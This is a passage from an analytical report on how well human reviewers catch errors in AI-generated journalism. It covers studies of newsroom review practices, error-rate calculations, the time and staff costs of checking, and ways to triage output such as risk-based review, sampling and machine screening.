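These averages mean that a reviewer who is less accurate on a subject than the software may make its output worse. They don't justify removing editors, because they count all errors equally, whereas a newsroom would accept several clumsy summaries to avoid one false accusation.

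Review can also work well. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people on court cases in which one side had not responded to a claim. The reviewers relied on some of the AI's wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes, and people and AI together usually did better than either alone. They assessed specific legal requirements, which may have made errors easier to find than in a finished news story. A newsroom could do something similar by asking a reviewer to confirm each name, figure and quotation.

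### Journalists and other experts

Experts also miss errors, and do not always agree on what counts as one. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts checked claims in news reports written by AI. Their agreement scored 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. An AI judge marked as false more than 200 claims that the experts had passed, and a fact-checker then rechecked these. In 60% of cases, the AI was right or had found a real ambiguity. For example, one report stated that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained.

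The AI judge was wrong about the other 40%, so it could not have replaced the experts. But using it to prompt a second look would have been useful more often than not.

In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025) set up a small newsroom where five journalism students turned articles into short videos, with GPT-4 drafting the scripts. An editor reviewed each video before publication. Over 14 weeks, the editor found 15 major and 19 minor problems in the first versions. The AI had introduced 11 of the major problems and 15 of the minor ones, and the students had performed them on camera.

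Two professional television journalists then made three videos each. The AI caused four of the six major problems in these videos and five of the eight minor ones. One script included the meaningless phrase "training my own railings". When the editor asked about it, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

These were mostly faults of style and storytelling, such as empty dialogue or too few facts, and the journalists were new to this kind of video. They usually rewrote about half of each script, but the researchers did not count how many faults this removed, so the study can't provide a catch rate. It does show that someone reading a script aloud can still miss its faults, and that a second person who hasn't worked with the AI can see faults the first has accepted.

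One of those faults was a form of bias in the AI's scripts for the students, which were relentlessly cheerful even about homelessness and domestic violence. A story about a charming small town read like an advertisement. The students repeatedly let this through at first but improved as the editor pointed it out. By their third video, neither professional's work needed changes.

### The Norwegian election quizzes

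Reisjå and Løvlie (2026), in *The GenAI Catch-22*, studied human review at the Norwegian broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the newspapers VG and Dagbladet around the September 2025 parliamentary election, when newsrooms had strong reason to be careful. Between January and November they held 13 interviews with nine people. Four were managers responsible for AI, interviewed before and after the election, and five were journalists. Reisjå was on study leave from NRK and had previously worked at VG, which helped with access but made her less of an outsider.

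All four organisations had trained their staff and required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication. The managers trusted journalists to be critical. TV2's manager was confident that "good and critical journalists and news editors will see through" faulty AI content.

The newsrooms dropped their boldest plans for AI when the systems proved too inaccurate and readers showed little interest in election chatbots. Three newsrooms had wanted chatbots to answer voters' questions, and NRK and TV2 had hoped to check politicians' claims during live debates. They were cautious about these plans, but their least visible use of AI caused more trouble.

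Each organisation publishes a quiz that asks readers about political issues and tells them which parties they agree with most. Readers completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times, in an election with 3.2 million votes. In 2025, the journalists who made the quizzes used generative AI extensively for the first time, for example to search the parties' programmes and summarise their positions.

TV2 gave the job to a student intern with experience in politics but not in journalism. She had training in how to assess AI output and asked further questions whenever an answer looked wrong, but she did not always check answers that looked right. The quiz ended up with "four or five errors", which she attributed to not checking enough or to mistaken definitions. Her method could catch only the errors she knew enough to suspect.

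The AI also put a loaded phrase, "working capital", into one of her questions. Opponents of Norway's wealth tax use the term to argue against it. When she sent the quiz round for comments, an economics journalist recognised the phrase, and she took it out. Human review caught this bias because the draft reached someone who knew how politicians use the term.

At NRK, a quiz maker had planned to use AI extensively, and NRK had added more parties and questions because it expected AI to save time. He found that the system made errors, some of them serious, and that correcting them took longer than doing the work himself. He stopped using the tool and was left with "an insane amount of work". He was the most experienced of the quiz makers and used AI the least. His experience may have helped him see the errors, but the newsrooms also used different tools, so experience may not fully explain the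 difference.

Dagbladet's journalist put the same questions to two AI systems and checked the facts when their answers differed. This is quicker than checking everything, but it misses errors the two systems share. He also used AI to help place the parties on a scale. Bias in those placements could send readers towards the wrong party even if none of the questions looked biased.

The journalists from NRK, VG and TV2 were convinced that AI had not affected their content. The Dagbladet journalist said, "I don't know, that's the honest answer." His answer is safer because Reisjå and Løvlie did not analyse the quizzes, and nobody made a version without AI for comparison.

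### The Catch-22

Reisjå and Løvlie argue that newsrooms face a Catch-22. Newsrooms need experts to find the errors in AI output, but if AI does the work through which people become experts, or lets newsrooms manage without experts, fewer people will be able to find those errors.

The quiz makers at TV2, VG and Dagbladet had never made such a quiz before and had little experience of political journalism. At TV2, an inexperienced person using AI let errors through, and a specialist found something she had missed.

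They inferred that using AI will erode expertise over time. The idea comes from older research on automation, which found that people's skills can decline when a machine does the work and they only supervise it. Ten months of interviews cannot show whether this is happening to Norwegian journalists. The intern also believed she got the job because TV2 wanted its political reporters for other work, so TV2 might have given the quiz to a beginner even without AI. Wang and colleagues saw no loss of skill in their 14-week study, but acknowledge that the result might have been different over a year.

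The study limits how far one can generalise from the Dutch newsrooms where Dodds and colleagues found "controlled change". Norwegian newsrooms also experimented carefully, wrote rules and abandoned tools that weren't good enough. But the quiz still depended on three things that a rule requiring human approval of AI output does not guarantee: an economics journalist having time to read it, the intern trusting that journalist's judgement, and TV2 continuing to employ someone with that knowledge.

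### Errors that reached readers

The residual error rate is the share of published items that still contain an error after all checks. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) comes closest to measuring it for AI-written news. Researchers examined 200 published articles and found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the 100 that software had identified as AI-generated and in five of the 100 it had identified as written by people. Typical errors were made-up quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events.

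That is a very poor record, but it may reflect newspapers publishing AI text unread as much as reviewers missing errors in text they did read. The comparison can't show how much each contributed.

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list on which ten of the 15 books did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI to compile it for a supplement that the paper bought from a syndicate. The listed authors were real, which made the titles believable. The writer had not looked the books up in a library catalogue, which would have taken a few minutes, and the paper's newsroom had not reviewed the supplement.

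The trade publication Press Gazette describes two cases where newsrooms did not know that AI was involved. A fake freelance writer called Margaux Blanchard used AI to pitch invented features, and publications printed some of them. Newspapers around the world also published an AI-manipulated picture from a Thai police force, supposedly of detectives dressed as showgirls for a drugs raid. Editors could have checked Blanchard's stories by trying to phone the people in them. The picture was harder to doubt because it came from the police, but it needed the same checks as one from a stranger.

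A rule on reviewing AI output does not help if nobody realises that the output came from AI. Press Gazette surveyed more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, and 64% said their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised AI use. Press Gazette was launching its own detection tool, so it had an interest in the result. Such a tool might have flagged Blanchard's text, but it only detects whether AI wrote an article, and a person can write a false claim just as easily. Checking the facts in all incoming work would have stopped both the reading list and the features.

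### Reviewers' own biases

Reviewers' own cognitive biases may also lead them to introduce or overlook errors. In *Cognitive Biases in Fact-Checking and Their Countermeasures*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2024) reviewed 221 cognitive biases from the literature and selected 39 that could affect fact-checking. These include automation bias, confirmation bias, which leads people to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and ingroup bias, which would make a checker more lenient towards their own party. Overconfidence can affect experts in particular.

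The count of 39 biases is not cause for much alarm, because two of the researchers included a bias if they could describe a plausible fact-checking situation in which it might arise, even if it was unlikely. A third reviewed their list. The researchers did not measure how often fact-checkers show these biases or how many wrong verdicts result.

They also propose 11 countermeasures, which a fact-checking organisation could apply roughly as follows:

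| Countermeasure | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Custom search engine | Keep other organisations' verdicts out of the results so that checkers don't copy them |
| Information about AI | Tell checkers when a suggestion comes from AI, and ask them to confirm or reject it |
| Discussion | Have checkers talk through a claim together |
| Engagement | Keep checkers interested and in a good mood |
| Instructions | Warn checkers beforehand that a claim may mislead them |
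| Evidence | Require checkers to support each verdict |
| Random assignment | Vary who checks which claims and in what order |
| Redundancy and diversity | Combine the verdicts of several people with different backgrounds |
| Revision | Ask checkers to go back over their answers, and give them feedback |
| Time | Allow enough of it for each claim |
| Training | Teach checkers how to assess claims and avoid common errors |

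Some of these measures can backfire. Asking for evidence may make people defend their original belief more stubbornly, and thinking for longer can strengthen the influence of the first thing they read. Soprano and colleagues warn that removing one bias may bring out another. Much of their evidence comes from work other than fact-checking, and they had not yet tried the full set of measures with a fact-checking organisation.

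Reviewers often see someone else's verdict before they judge a claim themselves. At PolitiFact, a reporter proposes a rating and agrees on it with an editor, then two more editors review it before the final vote. Soprano and colleagues point out that such a process may be prone to anchoring, where people stay too close to the first answer they see. If AI proposes the rating, every later reviewer starts from the AI's answer. One editor could instead rate the claim from the evidence alone, before seeing any other rating.

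### How many errors get through?

A newsroom can estimate its residual error rate from two numbers. If a share *e* of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, the share published with an error is *e* × (1 − *c*). Some invented figures show how much depends on the reviewers:

| Drafts with an error | Errors that reviewers catch | Published with an error |
|---|---|---|
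| 10% | 80% | 2% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% |

The last row shows why a better AI system may not lead to better articles. The system makes half as many errors, but reviewers have come to trust it and catch a smaller share of them. Readers see as many errors as in the first row.

This calculation assumes that reviewers never make a correct draft wrong, but participants in the experiment by Si and colleagues did so quite often. If reviewers introduce errors into a share *b* of the correct drafts, the residual error rate becomes *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *b*. With errors in 10% of drafts, a catch rate of 80% and errors introduced into 1% of correct drafts, the residual rate is 2.9%. If the AI improves until only 1% of drafts contain an error, the same reviewers would leave about 1.2% wrong, more than if the drafts were published unread. A newsroom can keep *b* low by requiring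 a source for every factual change.

A second reviewer seems likely to catch errors that the first one misses. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 drafts contain an error and the first reviewer catches 80. If the second reviewer also catches 80% of the errors they see, they would find 16 of the remaining 20, and four drafts, or 0.4% of the total, would be published with an error.

Suppose both reviewers check the drafts with the same AI tool, and 15 of the 20 errors the first reviewer missed were ones the tool had wrongly confirmed as correct. The second reviewer gets the same confirmation and misses those 15 too. Even if they catch four of the other five, 16 errors remain, four times as many as an independent reviewer would leave. Dagbladet may have run this risk. The journalist there told Reisjå and Løvlie that colleagues had checked the quiz, but he did not know whether they had used AI.

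People who work separately still make some of the same mistakes, because they tend to find the same things difficult. Jain and colleagues had an average of 5.5 people judge each sentence, and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If mistakes were unrelated, the majority verdict of five people who were each right 75% of the time would be right about 90% of the time. A second reviewer therefore adds most when they differ from the first, for instance by knowing the subject better or by starting from the source documents without the AI tool.

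Most newsrooms probably don't know what share of errors their reviewers catch, but they could measure it. An editor could put 50 drafts with known errors into the normal queue over a few months, count how many the reviewers correct, and withdraw the rest before publication. If some of the errors were loaded phrases or unfair comparisons, the newsroom would also learn whether its reviewers notice bias as often as wrong dates.

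## What does human checking cost, and can it keep pace with AI output?

Newsrooms adopt AI to work faster and publish more, and Simon argues that having a person approve every item undercuts both aims. Simon accepts that some tasks need less oversight than others, but thinks the tension remains because the point of AI is to reduce how often people step in. Figures from Norway suggest this argument is partly right. Someone who already knows the story can check a summary quickly enough to keep most of the time saved. But when AI produces thousands of answers or fact-checks, nobody has time to read them all.

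### A sum from Bergen

Trattner asked three Norwegian news organisations how much work their human checks take, and none had measured it. The most useful figures are estimates from the development editor of Bergens Tidende, which publishes 15 to 20 stories by its own reporters a day. A reporter needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check the AI's short version of a story they wrote, and an editor's check adds a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes.

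The table takes "a few seconds" to mean five:

| | Best case | Middle | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 5 min | 4 min | 3 min |
| Reporter's check | 5 sec | 1 min | 2 min |
| Editor's check | 1 min | 1.5 min | 2 min |
| Result per story | Nearly 4 min saved | 1.5 min saved | 1 min lost |

Across 20 stories, the newspaper would save almost 80 minutes a day in the best case and half an hour in the middle case, but lose 20 minutes in the worst case.

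This may be too harsh on AI, because an editor would probably also read a summary written by a person. If so, the editor's time counts on both sides, and AI saves at least a minute per story. But the editor guesses that one summary in ten needs a fix. If the estimates leave out these fixes and each takes four minutes, they add an average of 24 seconds per story.

A reporter who checks a summary in five seconds, the best case, has probably not read all of it, because five seconds is only enough time to read about 20 words.

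On the middle figures, the saving disappears once the reporter takes two and a half minutes to check the summary. Reporters can work faster than that because they already know what the summary should say. If it says that the council approved a new road, the reporter who sat through the meeting knows at once that the council only approved a study. Anyone else has to read the 800-word story first, which takes more than three minutes and uses up the saving before they start on the summary.

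The same difference may explain why office workers report spending much more time checking and fixing AI work. Trattner cites a survey of 3,200 employees by the software company Workday, in which rework used up nearly 40% of the time that AI had saved. In another survey of 1,150 American employees, each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't took nearly two hours to deal with. These are people's own estimates, and they concern longer documents than a news summary. But Trattner points out that the person checking office work is often a colleague who had no part in the task and must work out the correct answer before judging the AI's.

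Mediahuis may face this problem because no reporter gathers the stories that its AI agents write. According to Tobitt, the publisher hopes the agents will free its 2,000 journalists for interviews and other original reporting. Checks longer than those in Bergen would take up some of the time saved.

The Bergen figures come from an editor describing his own newsroom, which helps to fund Trattner's research centre. As far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake in an AI summary. That is plausible for such a narrow task, but timing the checks and reviewing a month of summaries for errors would provide much better evidence.

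A short check can be worth the time it takes. In September 2023, VG published an AI summary reporting that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. According to Social Europe's *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*, Haaland had posed as a Viking for a photographer, and the model had misread a word. Anyone who had read the article would have spotted the mistake in seconds.

### When nobody can read it all

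NRK ran into the limits of human review with its plan to check claims live in the 2025 election debates. Its AI manager told Reisjå and Løvlie that a debate might contain 300 claims, of which perhaps three were worth checking, but the system could not identify those three.

If the system had written a fact-check of every claim and an editor had spent ten minutes on each, one debate would have taken 50 hours to review, with 99% of the work spent on claims nobody needed checked. Reviewing only the three important claims would have taken half an hour. An editor could therefore have kept up if the system had selected the right claims.

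NRK also wanted to search TikTok for misleading narratives and foreign influence. The manager said staff could not go through 10,000 videos by hand, or 10,000 AI-generated fact-checks. Reviewing the fact-checks at five minutes each would take one person about 22 weeks, and the election would be over by then. NRK narrowed the project to videos published by parliamentary candidates and analysed which got the most engagement.

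Chatbots can produce even more text. During the 2024 US election, VG's chatbot answered about 100,000 questions and TV2's about 70,000. Reading VG's answers at one a minute would take a full-time employee most of a year, and readers expect a reply within seconds.

Sometimes a newsroom can keep up only by doing an easier check. Dagbladet has a tool that turns another outlet's article, such as one from the *Daily Mail*, into a draft within seconds, which a reporter then tidies up and publishes. The newspaper's AI manager said some people wrote three such stories in an evening alongside their own journalism, and that these were often the most-read stories of the day. A reporter can quickly compare the draft with the original article, but checking whether the original was right would mean phoning people or finding documents, which takes as long as it did before AI.

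Writing text will probably remain cheaper than checking it, even when machines do both. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models write false news articles and an AI agent fact-check them. The checking cost 3 to 169 times as much as the writing. The agent had to look for evidence, as fact-checkers do with a stranger's claim. A newsroom's own drafts should be cheaper to check because they come with their sources.

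### What AI saves elsewhere

A newsroom can spend longer on checks at the end if AI saves enough time at the start. Full Fact tested this with members of the Arab Fact-Checking Network, who used its claim-finding software in Arabic. More than 25 organisations took part, and 15 completed surveys before and after using the software. Before, only one of the 15 said media monitoring usually took less than an hour a day. Afterwards, eight said they could extract claims from speeches and interviews in under an hour.

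Thirteen could monitor more outlets than before. Twelve said they could now check speeches live and publish soon afterwards, which seven of them could not do before. This is a larger benefit than saving a few minutes on a summary, because a fact-check published during a speech can reach people before the claim has spread.

The evidence has weaknesses. Full Fact was assessing its own product and is looking for money to restore it. The organisations estimated their own savings, and at least ten did not complete both surveys. Those that found the software useless may have been less likely to respond.

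Finding claims faster does not make investigating them faster, either. The organisations published more than 145 fact-checks with the software's help in four months, or about 36 a month across the network. Full Fact gives no earlier figure for comparison, but people can review 36 a month. The software gave fact-checkers more claims to choose from and more time to work on them, but people still wrote the fact-checks.

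Djinn, a Norwegian tool that suggests possible stories to local journalists, has had a similar effect. Journalists now spend ten minutes a day going through possible stories instead of two to three hours, according to the Online News Association's *Case Study*. The middle case in Bergen allows two and a half minutes to check each AI summary, so a journalist who saves two hours could check about 48 of them if the newsroom chose to use the time for checking.

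Chris Quinn, editor of the Cleveland Plain Dealer, says that handing the writing to AI has given reporters the equivalent of an extra workday each week, according to The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human*. But the newspaper also pays a specialist to run the AI and check its drafts. If the specialist costs as much as a reporter, the desk has to free a day a week for five reporters to break even. The saving is also smaller if Quinn hasn't already deducted the time reporters spend checking the finished articles.

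### Fewer people to do the checking

The time AI saves helps with review only if newsrooms keep the people who could do it, and many have not. The Plain Dealer's newsroom has shrunk from some 400 employees in the late 1990s to 71, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* describes how Business Insider laid off a fifth of its staff in 2025 and later that year began a trial of AI-written stories overseen by editors. Business Insider's editor-in-chief says the tool suits quick stories where more reporting would add little, such as lottery results.

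Fact-checkers are in a worse position than most. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey of February 2026, 38.3% of organisations said they had cut full-time staff in 2025, while 23.4% had added staff. A year earlier, 14.9% had made cuts and 42.6% had grown. Finances are the main reason to expect more cuts. About three-quarters of organisations described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis, and Meta's fact-checking programme supplied 34.3% of the average organisation's revenue, down from 45.5%.

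The survey does not show how many fact-checkers lost their jobs. The share of organisations with more than 30 full-time employees rose from 7.8% to 15.6%, so total staff numbers may have fallen less than the cuts suggest. But 61.7% of organisations have ten employees or fewer, and they struggle to find a second person to review anything.

The number of fact-checking projects is falling slowly. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counts 437 active projects, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten opened in 2025 and more than 30 closed, though there are still more than twice as many as ten years ago. A 6% fall in two years would be manageable if the amount of material to check were stable, but AI can multiply a newsroom's output within hours.

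If four employees at a fact-checking organisation each spend an hour a day reviewing AI output, they can review 48 short summaries at five minutes each, or five verdicts if retracing the evidence behind each one takes 45 minutes. Reviewing 50 verdicts a day would take about ten times as much staff time, which some organisations would struggle to pay for. At $30 an hour, spending five minutes on each of NRK's 10,000 fact-checks would cost $25,000, and one in seven organisations in the Network's survey has an annual budget of $20,000 or less.

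### Ways to close the gap

A newsroom with more output than its reviewers can read can publish less, review only the riskiest items, review a sample, or have software screen the output first. An invented example can be used to compare these options. In two weeks, a newsroom's AI system writes 2,000 items, 5% of which contain an error. Of the 2,000, 600 are high-risk, such as those that accuse a named person, and they have the same error rate. One reviewer has 50 hours, needs five minutes per item, and corrects 80% of the errors in what they read. The screening software stops half of the faulty items and mistakenly stops 5% of the sound ones.

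| Approach | Reviewing time | Items published | Published with an error | High-risk items among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 167 hours | 2,000 | 20 | 6 |
| Publish only 600, with the usual mix of risks | 50 hours | 600 | 6 | 2 |
| Review the high-risk items only | 50 hours | 2,000 | 76 | 6 |
| Review a random 600 | 50 hours | 2,000 | 76 | 23 |
| Screen everything, then review the remaining high-risk items | 46 hours | 1,855 | 38 | 3 |

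The results depend on the assumptions, especially about how good the software is, but they help show what a newsroom gives up with each approach.

**Publishing less** is the only option that lets a single reviewer read every item in the hours available, but readers lose whatever the newsroom leaves out. A Croatian site called Moj Kraj ("my area") covers more than 124 towns from over 2,000 sources, such as council websites and notices about traffic or utilities, according to Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل غرف التحرير* (2026). Its founder, a software engineer, says conventional news organisations do not always have the time or money to follow such small sources. If the site published one item per town each day, reviewing each for five minutes would take more than ten hours. Requiring a person to read everything could leave some of these towns with no coverage. Still, publishing nothing may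 be better than publishing an unchecked verdict that calls someone a liar.

**Reviewing by risk** protects the people whom errors could harm most. In the example, it takes less than a third of the time of a full review and leaves no more errors in high-risk items, but 70 errors remain in items that nobody has read. Vold writes that a newsroom has to decide which errors are acceptable in its journalism, and the Norwegian managers whom Reisjå and Løvlie interviewed disagreed about this. Dagbladet's manager expected "some mistakes" while people experimented, but TV2's said that two or three errors in every story would not be acceptable.

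Governments have begun to recommend something similar for AI in general. In January 2026, Singapore published a governance model for AI agents in which people approve only critical and irreversible steps, according to Digi.no's *Menneskelig kontroll av KI*. Publishing an accusation would probably count as such a step.

RuntimeWire, an American technology site run largely by AI agents, comes close to this design. Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, describes how its founder, Ryan Merket, spotted a disclosure about OpenAI in the transcript of a conference talk and gave the transcript to the agents. They compared the disclosure with official material and records of earlier incidents. Merket judged the story newsworthy, and the first version appeared about six minutes after he supplied the transcript, three hours before *Wired* published the story.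 One human decision therefore need not slow publication much. But six minutes is not long enough for a person to retrace much of the evidence, so accuracy depended mostly on the agents.

A newsroom can also ban the riskiest subjects instead of having people review stories about them. At Redazione Zero, an Italian site, AI agents choose, write and check the news, and no person approves a story before publication. Its publisher, Emilio Salmeri, takes responsibility for the results and has set the strictest rules where he thinks that responsibility is greatest. The site does not cover crime or the courts and gives no medical advice. Readers can object to an article and should get a reply within 48 hours, and Salmeri decides on corrections. The bans prevent some very harmful mistakes, but they also prevent the site from reporting that a mayor is on trial, and the site can still misquote a politician.

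Sampling prevents few errors but is useful for measuring them. In the example, a random sample leaves almost four times as many errors in high-risk items as a review of those items would. But a newsroom that reads only risky items never learns how often the others are wrong, which a large enough random sample of them would show. If a reviewer finds no errors in 60 sampled items, the true error rate could still be about 5%. If there are none in 300, it is probably below 1%. Mondaq's *Humans In The Loop Won't Fix AI Hallucinations. Here's Why* describes the same trade-off in legal work, where checking afterwards can reveal systematic problems but may not undo a particular harm. A newsroom could give most of its reviewing time to risky items and an hour a week to a sample of everything else.

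**Screening by machine** does best in the table, but it saves less labour than it seems to. At VG, a second model checks the first model's suggestions, and journalists still check every one that passes. They should have fewer faults to fix, but they have just as many suggestions to read if the first model tries again after a rejection. Screening cuts the reading substantially only if people stop reading some of the suggestions that pass, which only software will then have checked.

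That software also costs money to run and produces false alarms. In the example, it stops 145 items, of which 95 are sound. Checking all 145 by hand to recover the sound ones, at five minutes each, would take another 12 hours and bring the total to 58 hours, which is more than the reviewer has. The newsroom could discard all 145 without looking. That is reasonable for summaries of press releases, but a false alarm might also stop an exclusive story.
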